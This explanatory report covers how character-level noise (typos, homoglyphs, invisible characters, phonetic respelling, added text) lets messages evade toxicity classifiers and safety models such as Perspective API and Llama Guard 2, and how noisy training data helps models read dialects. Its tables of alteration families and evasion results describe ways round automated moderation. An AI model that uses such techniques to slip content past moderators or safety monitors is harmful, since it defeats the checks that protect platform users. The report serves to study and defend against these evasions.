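# Character-level noise and automated content moderation: evasion, monitoring and defences

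## How do automated monitors read text, and why can one changed letter mislead them?

Content moderation means finding messages that break a platform's rules or the law, and deciding what to do about them. Big platforms carry far more text than people could read, so software checks most of it first, and often no person reviews it afterwards. The software processes a message as a string of numbers, while people recognise whole words at a glance, so changing a letter or two can make the software classify a message very differently from how a person would.

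Researchers use the term character-level noise for changes in which a writer or a program inserts, deletes, replaces or swaps single characters. It is one kind of perturbation, a change to a text that leaves its meaning recoverable to a human reader. Replacing a word with a synonym is another kind. Altered spelling is a word that a person has respelled on purpose.

Some users respell words so that a message gets past an automated monitor and still reaches its readers. Researchers, by contrast, add random spelling errors to training data so that language models handle dialects and typing mistakes better. Both practices are dual use, meaning that they can help or harm. Respelling can protect a dissident or an abuser, and a model that handles unusual spelling can help dialect speakers or an authority that wants to watch them. Both practices depend on how a monitor turns a message into a decision.

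### From message to decision

The simplest check in a moderation pipeline is a blocklist, a list of forbidden terms that software compares with each message. Twitch, the live-streaming site, gave its channel owners customisable lists in 2017. According to the company's announcement (Petrocelli, 2017), the site's chat filter, AutoMod, would instantly block any message containing a listed term. Discord, a chat service, still offers a ready-made word list and lets community owners write their own. Blocklists are predictable and need little computation, but an exact comparison fails if even one character differs, unless that variant is also on the list.

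Many services therefore add a classifier, a model that assigns a text to a category such as toxic or not toxic. It typically produces a score between 0 and 1, and the operator sets the threshold above which the service acts. Discourse, which makes forum software, documents a plug-in that prompts writers to confirm they want to publish a draft post if it scores above the forum owner's threshold. The documentation includes an affectionate sentence containing a swear word, which the standard toxicity model flags but a stricter "severe toxicity" model does not. Both models' scores come from Perspective API, a toxicity scorer run by Google's unit Jigsaw. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* lists December 31, 2026 as the API's last day.

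Some automated monitors act only when a score reaches a fixed threshold. The social network Bluesky sends images and video frames to a commercial classifier that returns 128 scores, then applies a cut-off of 0.96 for one category and 0.90 for another. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) points out that a post just under the threshold goes unlabelled, even if the violation is obvious to a human reviewer. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) examined 36 posts that the automated labelling had missed, and 22 of them had scores between 0.55 and the threshold. These scores are for pictures, not spelling, but they show that a monitor can detect signs of a violation without labelling the post, and that a small drop in the score can be enough to prevent a label.

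After a model scores a post, the platform still has to decide what to do with it. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model on Facebook and Instagram predicts whether a post is, for instance, hate speech, and a separate system determines whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to human reviewers. Meta's *How review teams work* (2024) adds that reviewers also handle cases the technology misses or cannot settle. Twitch leaves more to people, since AutoMod withholds a risky message from chat until a moderator approves or denies it.

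That human stage is shrinking. Large language models have already replaced half of Meta's human review requests, and for some types of content they are due to handle nine in ten by the end of 2026, according to Financial Times reporting summarised in heise's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026). Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reserves the most complex and high-impact decisions for people, including final decisions on appeals against disabled accounts. Employees told the Guardian that the AI systems wrongly remove posts and struggle with nuance, particularly outside English, according to Dupré's *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (2026). Meta replied that in its latest tests the systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Neither side was discussing spelling, but the change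 matters for misspelled text because a human reviewer sees shapes on a screen, whereas a language model receives the same coded units as the classifier before it.

### Two ways to be wrong

A monitor can miss a message that breaks the rules, or it can flag a harmless one, which is called a false positive. Recall is the share of rule-breaking messages that the monitor catches. The counts below are invented and assume 10,000 messages, of which 200 break the rules.

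| Situation | Violating, caught | Violating, missed | Harmless, flagged (false positives) | Harmless, passed | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold 0.80 | 150 | 50 | 98 | 9,702 | 75% |
| Threshold 0.60 | 180 | 20 | 490 | 9,310 | 90% |
| Threshold 0.80, after some users respell words | 110 | 90 | 98 | 9,702 | 55% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.60 adds 30 true positives and 392 false positives, and most of what the monitor now flags is harmless. Meta describes the same tradeoff, saying that technology removes millions of innocent posts if it is too aggressive and treats a screenshot of a banned image as something new if it is not aggressive enough.

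In the bottom row, the monitor misses 40 violating messages it used to catch because their writers changed a letter. Recall falls by 20 points, and the number of false positives stays the same. An operator who looks only at flagged messages sees 40 fewer and can't tell whether people are evading the monitor or behaving better. This kind of evasion leaves little trace in the monitor's own records, so measuring it requires a sample of messages that people have labelled independently.

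### From letters to a score

A computer stores each character as a number. In Unicode, the common standard for the world's scripts, the Latin letter "a" is 97 and the Cyrillic letter that looks just like it is 1072. Software treats the two as different characters, just as it does "a" and "z", unless someone has written a rule that equates them.

A program called a tokeniser then cuts the string of characters into tokens. Each token is an entry in a fixed vocabulary, often a whole word if the word is common and a piece of one if it is not. Character strings that appear often in a large body of text get their own entries, and the tokeniser builds everything else from fragments. A misspelling is a rare string, so the tokeniser usually splits it into fragments.

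Next, the model looks up each token's vector, a list of several hundred numbers. Training adjusts these numbers so that tokens used in similar ways have similar vectors. The lookup uses the token's position in the vocabulary, not its spelling, so two tokens that share most of their letters can have quite unrelated vectors.

The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In the base version of BERT, a language model from Google on which researchers have built a great many classifiers, there are 12 layers with 12 attention heads in each. An attention head is a small component that computes how much each token should draw on every other token in the message, and mixes their vectors accordingly. After the last layer, a simple classifier takes the vector of a special marker at the start of the sentence, multiplies it by a set of learned weights and adds a constant. That gives a single number,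 *z*, which a standard formula squeezes into the range from 0 to 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

*Fine-Tuning BERT with Character-Level Noise for Zero-Shot Transfer to Dialects* (Srivastava and Chiang, 2023) gives an example of how one changed letter can mislead a model. A German BERT had to sort short requests by what the user wanted, such as setting an alarm or asking about the weather. A German asking whether it will be sunny today writes "Wird es heute sonnig?", while the Swiss German sentence is "Isches hüt sunnig?" The word for "sunny", which should identify this as a weather request, differs by one vowel. But German BERT splits "sonnig" into "sonn" and "ig", and "sunnig" into "sun" and "nig", so the two spellings share five of their six letters but no tokens. What the model has learned about the vector for "sonn" doesn't directly help it with "sun". Spelling differences between national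 standards can cause the same problem. In another of the paper's examples, a model trained only on American text may split "colour" differently from "color" and interpret it differently.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a monitor on a German gardening forum flags any message about the weather that scores 0.80 or more. Suppose also that each token adds a fixed amount to *z*, although in a real BERT the contributions depend on one another. For the message "Wird es heute sonnig", the constant is −1.0, the first three words add 0.2 in total, "sonn" adds 2.6 and "ig" adds 0.1. That makes *z* 1.9 and the score 0.87, so the monitor flags the message. If the user writes "sunnig" instead, which a German reader would still easily understand, the last two contributions are replaced by 0.9 for "sun" and 0.0 for "nig". This lowers *z* to 0.1 and the score to 0.52, so the message goes through.

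Srivastava and Chiang say that this explanation is anecdotal and that they did no formal error analysis. Better evidence came from Tao, Friedland and Kong's later paper, *When Is Noise Response Universal?* (2026), which counted how many tokens shift when a text changes, across five families of tokenisers. With a tenth of the text corrupted, one character edit shifted 2.7 to 3.7 tokens, while one deleted word shifted 1.0 to 1.7. Deleting a word removes only that word's tokens, whereas a wrong letter makes the tokeniser re-split the whole word.

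They also tested whether the tokeniser is to blame. They gave the same further training to three models that use word pieces and to CANINE, which treats every character as its own token. With 10% of characters randomised, CANINE kept 70% of its performance on a sentence-similarity task, while the others kept 49–55%. When words were removed instead, all four did about equally well. This is good evidence that tokenisation causes much of the damage, though not all of it. For the same number of disturbed tokens, changing a word still moved a text's vector about three times as far as changing a character. The tests were in English, and none was a moderation task.

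A misspelling may therefore mislead some monitors more than others. In the same study, nine models varied far more in how they handled character noise than in how they handled missing words, and the differences shrank by about half among models that shared a tokeniser. The type of vocabulary also seems to matter. *TokSuite* (2025) observes that tokenisers that keep whole words as single tokens tend to be affected more, because one wrong character breaks a familiar word into unfamiliar fragments. In an example from *LiteToken* (2026), adding a third "s" to "assembly" turns one token into two, and the second, "sembly", is so rare that some models have hardly learned how to process it.

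*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026), reviewing earlier work, notes that models recover some information about the characters inside their tokens (the word pieces they process), and that larger models generally do so better. The sonnig example comes from a small model of an older type, and a current large language model may well handle it.

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Perturbations Propagate*, fed clean and damaged text to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and measured how far the two continuations differed, on a scale where 0 means identical. At a noise rate of 5%, random character replacement scored 0.54, keyboard typos 0.51, random word replacement 0.21 and synonyms 0.13. These rates aren't equivalent, because changing 5% of characters damages many more words than changing 5% of words. If each letter has a one-in-twenty chance of changing, about 23%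 of five-letter words end up with at least one wrong letter. The ranking also depends on the measure. Judged by the probability the model assigned to the text, character noise did more harm than random token replacement at 5% but less at 30%. The results therefore support only a modest conclusion, that sparse spelling noise disrupts a model like GPT-2 more than the small number of changed characters would suggest.

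### Kinds of altered spelling, and where each one bites

Srivastava and Chiang added random noise to their training data using four operations, which they illustrate with the word "straw": inserting a letter ("sjtraw"), deleting one ("staw"), replacing one ("strow") or swapping two neighbouring letters ("strwa"). People who respell words on purpose use a wider range of changes. The types of change below differ mainly in which part of the pipeline they disturb first.

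| Family | What changes | Part of the pipeline it disturbs first |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors | A wrong, missing, extra or swapped letter, as in "strwa" | Exact match with the blocklist, then the cut into tokens |
| Repeated letters | A letter drawn out, as in "sooo" | Exact match with the blocklist, then the cut into tokens |
| Digits or symbols for letters | A character that resembles a letter takes its place, such as a zero for an "o" | Character codes, and with them the blocklist and the tokens |
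| Homoglyphs | A character that looks like another but has a different code | Character codes, with little or no change on the screen |
| Invisible characters | A code that takes up no visible space | Character codes and the cut into tokens, with no change on the screen |
| Spacing | A gap inside a word, or none between two words | The division into words, on which many blocklists and tokenisers rely |
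| Spelling by sound | A form that sounds the same when read aloud, as in "nite" for "night" | The blocklist, then tokens and their vectors |

Homoglyphs and invisible characters change the codes that make up a word but can leave it looking the same on screen. A human reader may therefore see only the ordinary word, but a program that checks for these characters can detect them easily, since few people mix alphabets within a word by accident. Cleaning software, some of it built on Unicode's standards, targets these characters. A phonetic spelling such as "nite" is visible to the reader but contains only ordinary letters, so a filter for unusual codes misses it. Software needs some knowledge of pronunciation or context to recover "night".

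Most of these forms also appear in innocent writing. People repeat letters for emphasis, mistype on small screens and write their dialect as it sounds. A rule that treats odd spelling as suspicious in itself would flag many harmless people.

None of the families in the table directly affects the later stages. The threshold does not change, and a human reviewer can easily read the altered message. But the earlier stages largely decide which messages reach a reviewer, so the reviewer may never see it.

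### Stating the problem exactly

Edit distance gives the size of a change. It is the smallest number of single-character changes that turns one text into another, so "sonnig" and "sunnig" lie at distance 1. (A swap of neighbours counts as one change in some versions of the measure and as two in the most common one, which allows only insertion, deletion and replacement.)

Let *x* be a message that breaks the rules, *h*(*x*) the label that human readers give it, *s*(*x*) the classifier's score and *τ* the threshold, so that the monitor flags *x* when *s*(*x*) ≥ *τ*. An evasion with a budget of *k* edits is a second text *x′* that meets all of these conditions:

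- distance(*x*, *x′*) ≤ *k*
- *h*(*x′*) = *h*(*x*)
- *s*(*x*) ≥ *τ* and *s*(*x′*) < *τ*

Under this definition, the changed text stays close to the original and keeps its human label, but the classifier's decision changes. If the inequalities are reversed and the original message is harmless, the same definition describes a false positive caused by a misspelling.

The condition about the human label matters because edit distance is a poor guide to what people understand. Deleting one letter turns "friend" into "fiend". Replacing every letter of a long word with a homoglyph makes the edit distance as large as the word's length, yet a reader may notice nothing. Researchers like edit distance because a computer can calculate it, but they have to ask people whether a text still means the same to them, or assume that it does.

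The definition also shows why defence is hard. A 50-letter message in a 26-letter alphabet has roughly 2,500 different texts within one edit of it and about three million within two. Many of those are unreadable or mean something else, but to be safe against the whole edit budget, a monitor must classify every readable one correctly. A writer can evade it by finding just one readable text that it misclassifies.

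For the same reason, random errors and deliberately chosen ones test a model differently. Random errors show how the model does on average when a text is slightly changed, while a determined writer looks for the change that misleads it most. Chan and colleagues compared the two by changing the same positions in a text, putting in either a random token or one found by searching for the token that would make the model's predictions worst. The chosen tokens did more damage in all six models they tried. Such a search uses the model's internal calculations, which people posting on a platform do not have, so they rely on trial and error and each other's advice.

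### Which part of the model fails?

Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, trained BERT and the closely related RoBERTa to detect toxic text and then attacked them. They switched off one attention head at a time, by setting its output to zero, to find out which heads the attack depended on. One set of classifiers used Jigsaw, a dataset of comments written by people. The other used ToxiGen, a collection of statements an earlier language model generated about 13 minority groups. They repeated the main experiments on Llama Guard 2, a safety model from Meta with 8 billion parameters and 1,024 heads.

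Their attack changed words rather than characters. With full access to the model, it shifted a message's vectors in whatever direction increased the error, then replaced each shifted vector with the nearest real token. In one printed example, "observations" becomes "terms". The study therefore offers no direct evidence about altered spelling. A respelled word first causes errors in the tokeniser, before any attention head processes it, and it is an open question whether the same heads would then fail.

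On messages where the attack had succeeded, RoBERTa's accuracy on Jigsaw was close to zero, and switching off a single attention head raised it by 70.4 percentage points. For Llama Guard 2 on ToxiGen, switching off the best single head raised it by 37.3 points. When the researchers picked heads using one half of the BERT and RoBERTa attacks and tested them on the other half, the results agreed to within a point, so the choice of heads was not a fluke of the sample.

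It is unclear how much this would help a moderator. The near-zero starting point was almost guaranteed, because the researchers measured it only on successful attacks, which made up 32.6% of attempts against RoBERTa on Jigsaw. Most of those successes also made the classifier call a harmless comment toxic, rather than helping a toxic one evade detection. The test set held 7,400 comments, of which 583 were toxic, and the attack succeeded 2,415 times, so at least 1,832 of the successes, about three quarters, must have involved harmless comments.

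This head is RoBERTa's main detector of toxicity on this dataset. Switching it off makes the classifier less likely to label any message toxic, which corrects many false alarms. When the researchers switched off the two most vulnerable heads and varied the mix of attacked messages, the recovery was 87 points where 10% were toxic and 10 points where 90% were. (For RoBERTa on ToxiGen, it rose from 27 points to 38.) The repair therefore seems to recover far fewer than 70 points for toxic comments that slip past a Jigsaw-trained monitor.

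The loss on unattacked text also depends in the same way on the share of toxic comments. Furniturewala and Zubiaga report a loss of 0.6 points or less on the natural Jigsaw test set, where 7.9% of comments are toxic. On a set that is half toxic, switching off RoBERTa's one key head lowered performance by 11.58 points. They did not measure the loss for Llama Guard 2. It may be smaller, because that model's vulnerable heads are mostly in the first two layers, while the heads it needs for ordinary classification are in layers 7 to 14, and the top ten heads in each group do not overlap.

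The researchers also found that vulnerability differed between the groups that the messages were about, though they measured this by how much accuracy recovered for each group once two heads were switched off. For BERT on Jigsaw, the gain was 49.7 points for attacked comments that mention Black people, 57.5 for White people and 90.0 for Hindus. On ToxiGen, it ranged from 9.8 points for statements about Chinese people to 43.2 for those about Native Americans. A defence that looks good on average can evidently leave some groups with much less protection than others. The exact ranking is not very reliable, though, because several of the Jigsaw groups, including Hindus, had fewer than 30 attacked examples, and ToxiGen had only about 700 per model across all 13 groups.

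## Why do researchers add spelling noise to training data?

A model trained only on standard spelling often does badly on text spelled any other way, and an easy remedy is to misspell some of its training data on purpose. Researchers first tried this in machine translation, to handle typing errors, and later applied it to dialects.

### From typing errors to dialects

Belinkov and Bisk (2017), in *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation*, collected real misspellings, partly from Wikipedia's edit histories, and inserted them into text for translation. They scored the output with BLEU, which measures from 0 to 100 how closely a translation matches a human one. One French-to-English model's score fell from 42.5 to 17.4. Training on misspelt text helped, but mostly against the same kind of misspelling. After training on keyboard slips, where a neighbouring key replaces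 the right one, the model's score on such slips rose from 8.3 to 38.9, while its score on swapped letters stayed at about 10.5.

"Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation" reports that no model trained only on artificial noise coped well with human spelling errors. Of about 40 German errors examined, roughly a third spelled the word as it sounds and another third left out letters. The artificial noise included neither kind of error.

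Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation*, added random deletions and insertions to the kinds of spelling noise used in training. They left 60% of training tokens unchanged and applied each of four kinds of error to 10%. On German text with as many human misspellings as their collection could supply, BLEU rose from 12.5 to 23.3, while on clean text it fell by 0.7 points. Deletion had the largest effect, as leaving it out of training lowered the score on the misspelled text by 8.4 points, compared with only 0.3 for swaps.

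The same training made almost no difference on Reddit posts. Karpukhin and colleagues point out that people on social media do not misspell very much. They use new words, slang and deliberate short forms, such as "catho" for the French "catholique", which is several edits away from the original.

Dialects looked like a more promising case for spelling noise. They usually have hardly any labelled training data, so developers depend on zero-shot transfer, in which a model trained on the standard language is used on a dialect that was absent from its training data. Many dialects differ from the standard in pronunciation, and writers spell them as they sound. For a model trained on standard German, Swiss German therefore partly resembles German with typing errors, such as "sunnig" for "sonnig".

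### The noising procedure

The version that Srivastava and Chiang used in 2023 goes through the training text word by word:

1. With probability *p*, called the noise level, select the word. Otherwise leave it alone. Numbers, symbols and punctuation never change.
2. Choose one position in the word at random.
3. Choose one of four operations at random: insert a random letter from the language's alphabet, delete the letter at that position, replace it with a random letter, or swap it with the next one.

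These steps turn "straw" into forms such as "strow" or "strwa". Each word changes at most once, so even at a noise level of 100% a word contains only one error.

When researchers add misspellings to a training sentence, they keep its label, so the model has to learn to give the same answer for both spellings. A misspelt question about the weather, for example, is still labelled as a question about the weather. "Straw" alone has about 280 misspelt variants, far more than will appear in training, so memorising them would not help the model much.

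Researchers can add noise in pre-training, when a model learns from a large body of unlabelled text, or in fine-tuning, when it learns a particular task from labelled examples. Srivastava and Chiang added noise only in fine-tuning, and always kept a clean copy of the data. Their "joint" training set adds one noisy copy that mixes the four operations, while their "stacked" set adds four noisy copies, one for each operation. At noise level *p*, the share of all words that contain an error is *p*/2 in the joint set and 4*p*/5 in the stacked set.

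### What the first dialect experiments found

Aepli and Sennrich (2021), in *Improving Zero-Shot Cross-lingual Transfer Between Closely Related Languages*, altered 10–15% of the tokens in a sentence, using every operation above except swaps. Their main task was part-of-speech tagging (labelling each word as a noun, an article and so on). They fine-tuned a German BERT on standard German and tested it on Swiss German. Noise raised its accuracy from 50.66% to 72.77%.

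That was their most favourable setting. With multilingual BERT, which started from a higher score, accuracy rose from 73.14% to 77.11%. For the other closely related pairs, gains ranged from 1.5 points (Icelandic to Faroese) to 6.7 points (Finnish to Karelian). Results for distant pairs were inconsistent. A model trained on German lost 5.8 points on Old French, while one trained on French gained 5.1 points on Karelian, an unrelated language.

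The stage at which noise was added also made a big difference. When Aepli and Sennrich continued pre-training the German model on noisy text but fine-tuned it on clean text, it reached only 53.88%, compared with 52.08% with clean text at both stages.

Their error analysis suggests why noise helped. Without noise, the model had learned that an unfamiliar string is probably a name or a foreign word. It labelled the Swiss German article "d" as foreign because "d" occurred in the German training data only as a French word. Noisy training made unfamiliar strings common among all kinds of words, so the model relied more on the neighbouring words. The model trained with noise made 98% fewer errors on "gsi", the Swiss German for "been", although no single edit turns the German "gewesen" into "gsi". The noise evidently does not have to imitate the dialect closely.

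Srivastava and Chiang tested three tasks, each with a different source language. The table gives the score without noise and the best score among eight noisy versions. The last two columns describe the tokens in the test data.

| Training → test | Task | No noise (%) | Best with noise (%) | Lexical overlap (%) | Mean length of unseen tokens (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German → Swiss German | Intent | 74.9 | 95.3 | 84.7 | 4.4 |
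| German → South Tyrolean | Intent | 59.5 | 91.7 | 89.1 | 4.8 |
| German → Dutch | Intent | 37.0 | 77.0 | 83.7 | 4.2 |
| German → English | Intent | 78.0 | 79.3 | 79.4 | 4.3 |
| Italian → Neapolitan | Intent | 79.9 | 93.4 | 90.2 | 5.2 |
| Romanian → Moldavian | News topic | 85.7 | 84.9 | 97.3 | 6.3 |
| Spain → Latin America (mean of four varieties) | Sentiment | 60.8 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 5.9 |

Adding spelling noise to the training data nearly closed the performance gap between dialect and standard language on intent classification, the task of sorting short requests by what the user wants. German BERT scored 98–99% on standard German with or without the noise. Picking the best of eight versions by their test scores slightly inflates the results, but gains of 13 to 40 points are far too large to come from that.

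The Swiss German and South Tyrolean figures may be swapped. *BERTwich* (Srivastava and Chiang, 2023), a follow-up with the same German model and benchmark, reports scores without noise of 59.7% for Swiss German and 79.9% for South Tyrolean. Adding noise during fine-tuning raised these to 90.1% and 95.0%, so the method works well on both dialects whichever labels are right.

In the first study, the stacked sets did better than the joint ones at the same noise level, by about 4 points on average for German. The amount of noise probably explains this more than its arrangement. A joint set at 75% and a stacked set at 50% contain similar shares of altered words (37.5% and 40%), and their average scores were almost the same (75.1% and 75.2%). Too little noise did not help some dialects. Neapolitan, for example, stayed at 79.9% with a joint set at 25%, where one word in eight contains an error.

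### Why noise failed on some tasks

Srivastava and Chiang attribute the failures partly to the tasks. A request to set an alarm usually contains a word that identifies it, and training with noise helps the model recognise that word in another spelling. The topic or sentiment of a longer text depends less on single words. The compilers of the Romanian and Moldavian news collection had also removed names to make it harder to classify texts by single words.

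They also measured how much vocabulary the training and test data share. Let *S* be the set of distinct tokens in the training data of the source language, and *T* the set of distinct tokens in the test data of the target language. Then

lexical overlap = |*S* ∩ *T*| / |*T*|

If a Swiss German test set contained 1,000 distinct tokens and 847 of them also appeared in the German training data, the overlap would be 84.7%. The researchers calculated the average length of the tokens that do not overlap. Short unseen tokens are mostly fragments of respelt words, which noisy training prepares a model for. Long ones are more likely to be meaningful words that were absent from the fine-tuning data. For example, the German data has "Alarm" where the Swiss German has "Wecker", and random misspelling will not connect the two.

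On this account, the Spanish varieties are poor candidates for added noise because their overlap is low and their unseen tokens are long. Moldavian's unseen tokens are also long, but they make up only 2.7% of its vocabulary, so adding noise can help only a little.

The measure is suggestive, but the Spanish case fits it less well than it seems to. Test tweets from Spain itself overlap with the Spanish training data by only 62.8%, and their unseen tokens average 5.9 characters, almost the same as for Latin America. Dialect therefore can't explain the low overlap. A likelier cause is the small training set of 1,126 tweets.

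There was also little dialect gap to close. Of the four Latin American varieties, only Peruvian scored far below European Spanish, and the Romanian model did better on Moldavian (85.7%) than on Romanian (77.7%). English is another problem for the theory, because its overlap and token length are close to those of Dutch, where noise gained 40 points. Srivastava and Chiang guess that English has too many loanwords. They acknowledge that their experiments cannot separate the effect of the task from that of the vocabulary, because each task came with its own source language.

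Aepli and Sennrich, by contrast, found that noise did help with Romanian and Moldavian topics, using the same news collection. The two results are easier to reconcile than they first appear:

| | Aepli and Sennrich | Srivastava and Chiang |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Multilingual BERT | Romanian BERT |
| Noise level | 10% | 25–100% |
| Moldavian → Romanian | 63.3% to 68.5% | Not tested |
| Romanian → Moldavian | 81.7% to 83.0% | 85.7% to between 80.0% and 84.9% |

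Srivastava and Chiang did not test the direction that showed the large gain. In the direction both teams tested, one team found a gain of 1.4 points and the other a loss of 0.8 or more. Srivastava and Chiang's confidence intervals for the noisy models, from five runs each, extend 1.5 to 4.5 points either way, so a difference of this size could easily be chance. If the disagreement is real, it may be because the Romanian model started 4 points higher and had less room to improve. The heavier noise may also have lowered its accuracy somewhat.

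### Do the gains hold for newer models?

Training on spelling noise can improve a model's accuracy, but the gains are usually small. In *Add Noise, Tasks, or Layers?*, Blaschke, Körner and Plank (2025) trained three BERT-like models on Norwegian with 10%, 20% or 30% of words altered, and tested them mainly on Norwegian dialects. Noise improved scores by at most 1.2 points on recognising intents (what the user wants) and 1.3 on slot filling (picking out details such as a time or a place). The models already classified over 96% of intents correctly without noise, so there was little room to improve. One model rose from 96.3% to 97.5%, which removed about a third of its remaining errors.

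Other researchers have tried to make the noise resemble real dialects. *DialUp!* (2025) describes a way to adapt an existing translation model to unseen dialects without using any data from them. One part of the method alters words according to regular sound differences between a standard language and its relatives.

Srivastava and Chiang (2026), in *Different Perturbations, Different Mechanisms*, compared that sound-based component with plain random noise, using Llama-2-7B, Meta's 7-billion-parameter language model. They continued its pre-training on German, Italian and Arabic text in five ways, including a clean-text control, and tested the resulting models on nine combinations of language and task. Random character noise gave the best dialect score in six of the nine. It beat the sound-based noise in eight, which agrees with Aepli and Sennrich's finding that linguistically motivated rules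 for replacing letters made little difference.

This is the most informative of the newer studies because its clean-text control separates the effect of noise from the benefit of extra training. Averaged over the nine combinations, training with character noise improved on the original model by 4.3 points, but training on clean text alone improved on it by 2.8. Noise accounted for 3.8 of the 5.7 points gained for German and none of the gain for Arabic. This is probably because Llama-2's tokeniser already splits standard Arabic into pieces averaging 1.1 characters, so dialect spellings can hardly fragment the words any further.

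Accuracy in identifying intent in Swiss German rose from 53.0% to 60.0% after training with character noise, compared with 51.9% after training on clean text. For Neapolitan, it rose from 70.4% to 76.5% with noise, compared with 74.1% with clean text. These scores are far below the 90% or more that the much smaller BERT models reached, but the set-ups differ. The 2026 study added noise only in pre-training, then froze the language model and trained a simple classifier on the vectors it produced from clean text. In the earlier experiments, most of the benefit came from adding noise during fine-tuning.

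The researchers also measured how similar a model's vectors are for a standard sentence and its dialect version, on a scale where 1 means they point in the same direction. For German, the similarity was 0.78 in the original model, 0.85 after training on clean text and 0.90 after training on text with character noise. The more the noise raised this similarity, the more the dialect scores tended to improve (a correlation of 0.81).

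A smaller trial with Alibaba's Qwen2-7B had similar results on most tasks, although noise slightly lowered scores for recognising names. Both models were old by the time of the study and much smaller than the leading systems of late 2026.

Training on noisy text may help larger models less. Kojima, Matsuo and Iwasawa (2025), in *Continual Pre-training on Character-level Noisy Texts Makes Decoder-based Language Models Robust*, tried it on five models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, all in English. On a news-topic test where about half the words contained an error, it added 5.8 points for the smallest model and 3.6 for the largest. On a test of correcting real typos, the gains were 10.3 and 1.1. The researchers suggest that larger models have already learned many common typos from the web. They did not test dialects, and this explanation may not apply to a rarely written dialect, which models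 have probably seen less often than common typos.

### The same operations in other hands

The training procedure uses the same four operations that people use to get past a monitor, so a researcher's script and a user can both produce "strow". Belinkov and Bisk described their training on noisy text as a form of adversarial training, which means training on inputs that make a model fail. Srivastava and Chiang acknowledge that others could use synthetic noise for attacks.

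Researchers alter text before or during training and supply the correct label, whereas users alter messages after the model is in service, supply no label, and choose which words to change in a different way. Users can also try another spelling if the first one fails. The model cannot learn from these attempts unless someone collects and labels them and retrains it.

Random noise also treats all words alike. In a ten-word message with one telltale word, a noise level of 15% leaves that word untouched 85% of the time. Someone who wants to evade a monitor changes that word every time and can leave the other nine alone. The training noise is also unlikely to include the exact spelling they choose. The procedure turns "straw" into "strow" with a probability of *p*/520, so at a noise level of 50% this happens about once per thousand occurrences. A noise-trained model therefore has to generalise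 from other misspellings. The dialect results show that it often can, but they are averages over ordinary sentences, and none of these experiments involved a toxicity classifier.

The training noise also uses only the letters of one alphabet and makes only one change to a word, so it includes no digits standing in for letters, homoglyphs, invisible characters or gaps inside words. Some of what the model learns may still carry over to unfamiliar changes. Kojima and colleagues tested their models on changes missing from the training noise, such as a hyphen or a capital letter in the middle of a word. On a mixture of these, the largest model gained 3.1 points on news topics, nearly as much as on the kinds of noise used in training. On film reviews, it gained only 0.7 points, compared with 2.1 on the kinds used in training.

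## How much accuracy do classifiers lose in controlled tests?

Researchers measure how altered spelling affects a toxicity classifier by altering texts that people have already labelled and counting how many more the classifier gets wrong. Reported losses range from about 5 percentage points to nearly all of a classifier's advantage over guessing. Part of that variation comes from differences between classifiers and languages, and a good deal comes from which altered texts the researchers kept and whether they altered harmless texts as well as toxic ones.

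### Nine detectors and nine kinds of alteration

In *ContiGuard*, Kang, Miao and colleagues (2026) built an English test set, DynEscape, and also used it to train their own detector. They took comments from a Jigsaw collection, compiled about 5,600 words that tend to influence toxicity scores, and used a program to alter 20% of the words in each comment.

The program altered text in nine ways. Six changed characters within a word by inserting symbols, repeating letters, swapping letters, removing letters, replacing letters with look-alikes or masking letters with symbols. The seventh replaced a word or phrase with an abbreviation or slang. The last two kept the original wording and added text before it, either unrelated harmless words or an introduction in which the writer posed as an expert.

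Kang and colleagues then tested nine existing detectors: two commercial services (Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service) and seven fine-tuned models. All nine did worse on altered text, with relative losses from 14.4% to 35.8%. In the table, the figures for ordinary text are calculated from each detector's average and its relative loss. The columns for character changes and added text each show an average over the kinds in that group.

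| Detector | Ordinary text (%) | Character changes (%) | Abbreviations (%) | Added text (%) | Average of all nine kinds (%) | Relative loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective API | 87.4 | 66.8 | 50.9 | 65.4 | 64.73 | 25.9 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 83.6 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 82.8 | 62.53 | 25.2 |
| ToxBERT | 72.1 | 58.1 | 58.4 | 74.2 | 61.69 | 14.4 |
| ToxRoBERTa | 82.8 | 50.9 | 51.4 | 67.5 | 54.65 | 34.0 |
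| Detoxify, original | 89.4 | 60.2 | 56.0 | 73.8 | 62.75 | 29.8 |
| Detoxify, multilingual | 87.0 | 62.3 | 52.6 | 74.3 | 63.88 | 26.6 |
| Detoxify, unbiased | 85.8 | 51.9 | 51.6 | 79.4 | 57.93 | 32.5 |
| ParaDetox | 86.9 | 51.5 | 51.2 | 71.1 | 55.79 | 35.8 |
| DeTox | 81.6 | 59.2 | 50.2 | 60.3 | 58.48 | 28.3 |

The loss of accuracy differed greatly between the groups of changes. Across the nine detectors, mean accuracy was about 84% on ordinary text, 72% with added text, 58% with character changes and 53% with abbreviations. Added text had almost no effect on OpenAI's service, so nearly all of its loss came from the other seven kinds of change. The overall averages therefore understate how much accuracy most of these detectors lose when spelling is altered.

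Perspective did better than the other classifiers on character changes, possibly because the version introduced in 2022 is, as Jigsaw's engineers described it, a character-level model. CANINE, which also reads single characters, coped better with spelling noise than models that use word pieces. Perspective did no better than the others on abbreviations, where reading characters doesn't help because an abbreviation shares few of them with the original phrase.

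The multilingual version of Detoxify scored 82.5% on text with look-alike characters, while the other eight detectors scored between 49.9% and 64.8%. Multilingual Detoxify's tokeniser may convert many look-alikes to ordinary letters before it splits the text into tokens, in which case most of the alteration would never reach the classifier.

### What the percentages mean

Kang and colleagues balanced toxic and harmless comments one to one before altering them, so random guessing would score about 50%. An accuracy of 65% is therefore only about 15 percentage points better than chance. The lowest scores in the test, between 49.9% and 51%, are about what a detector would get by giving every text the same label.

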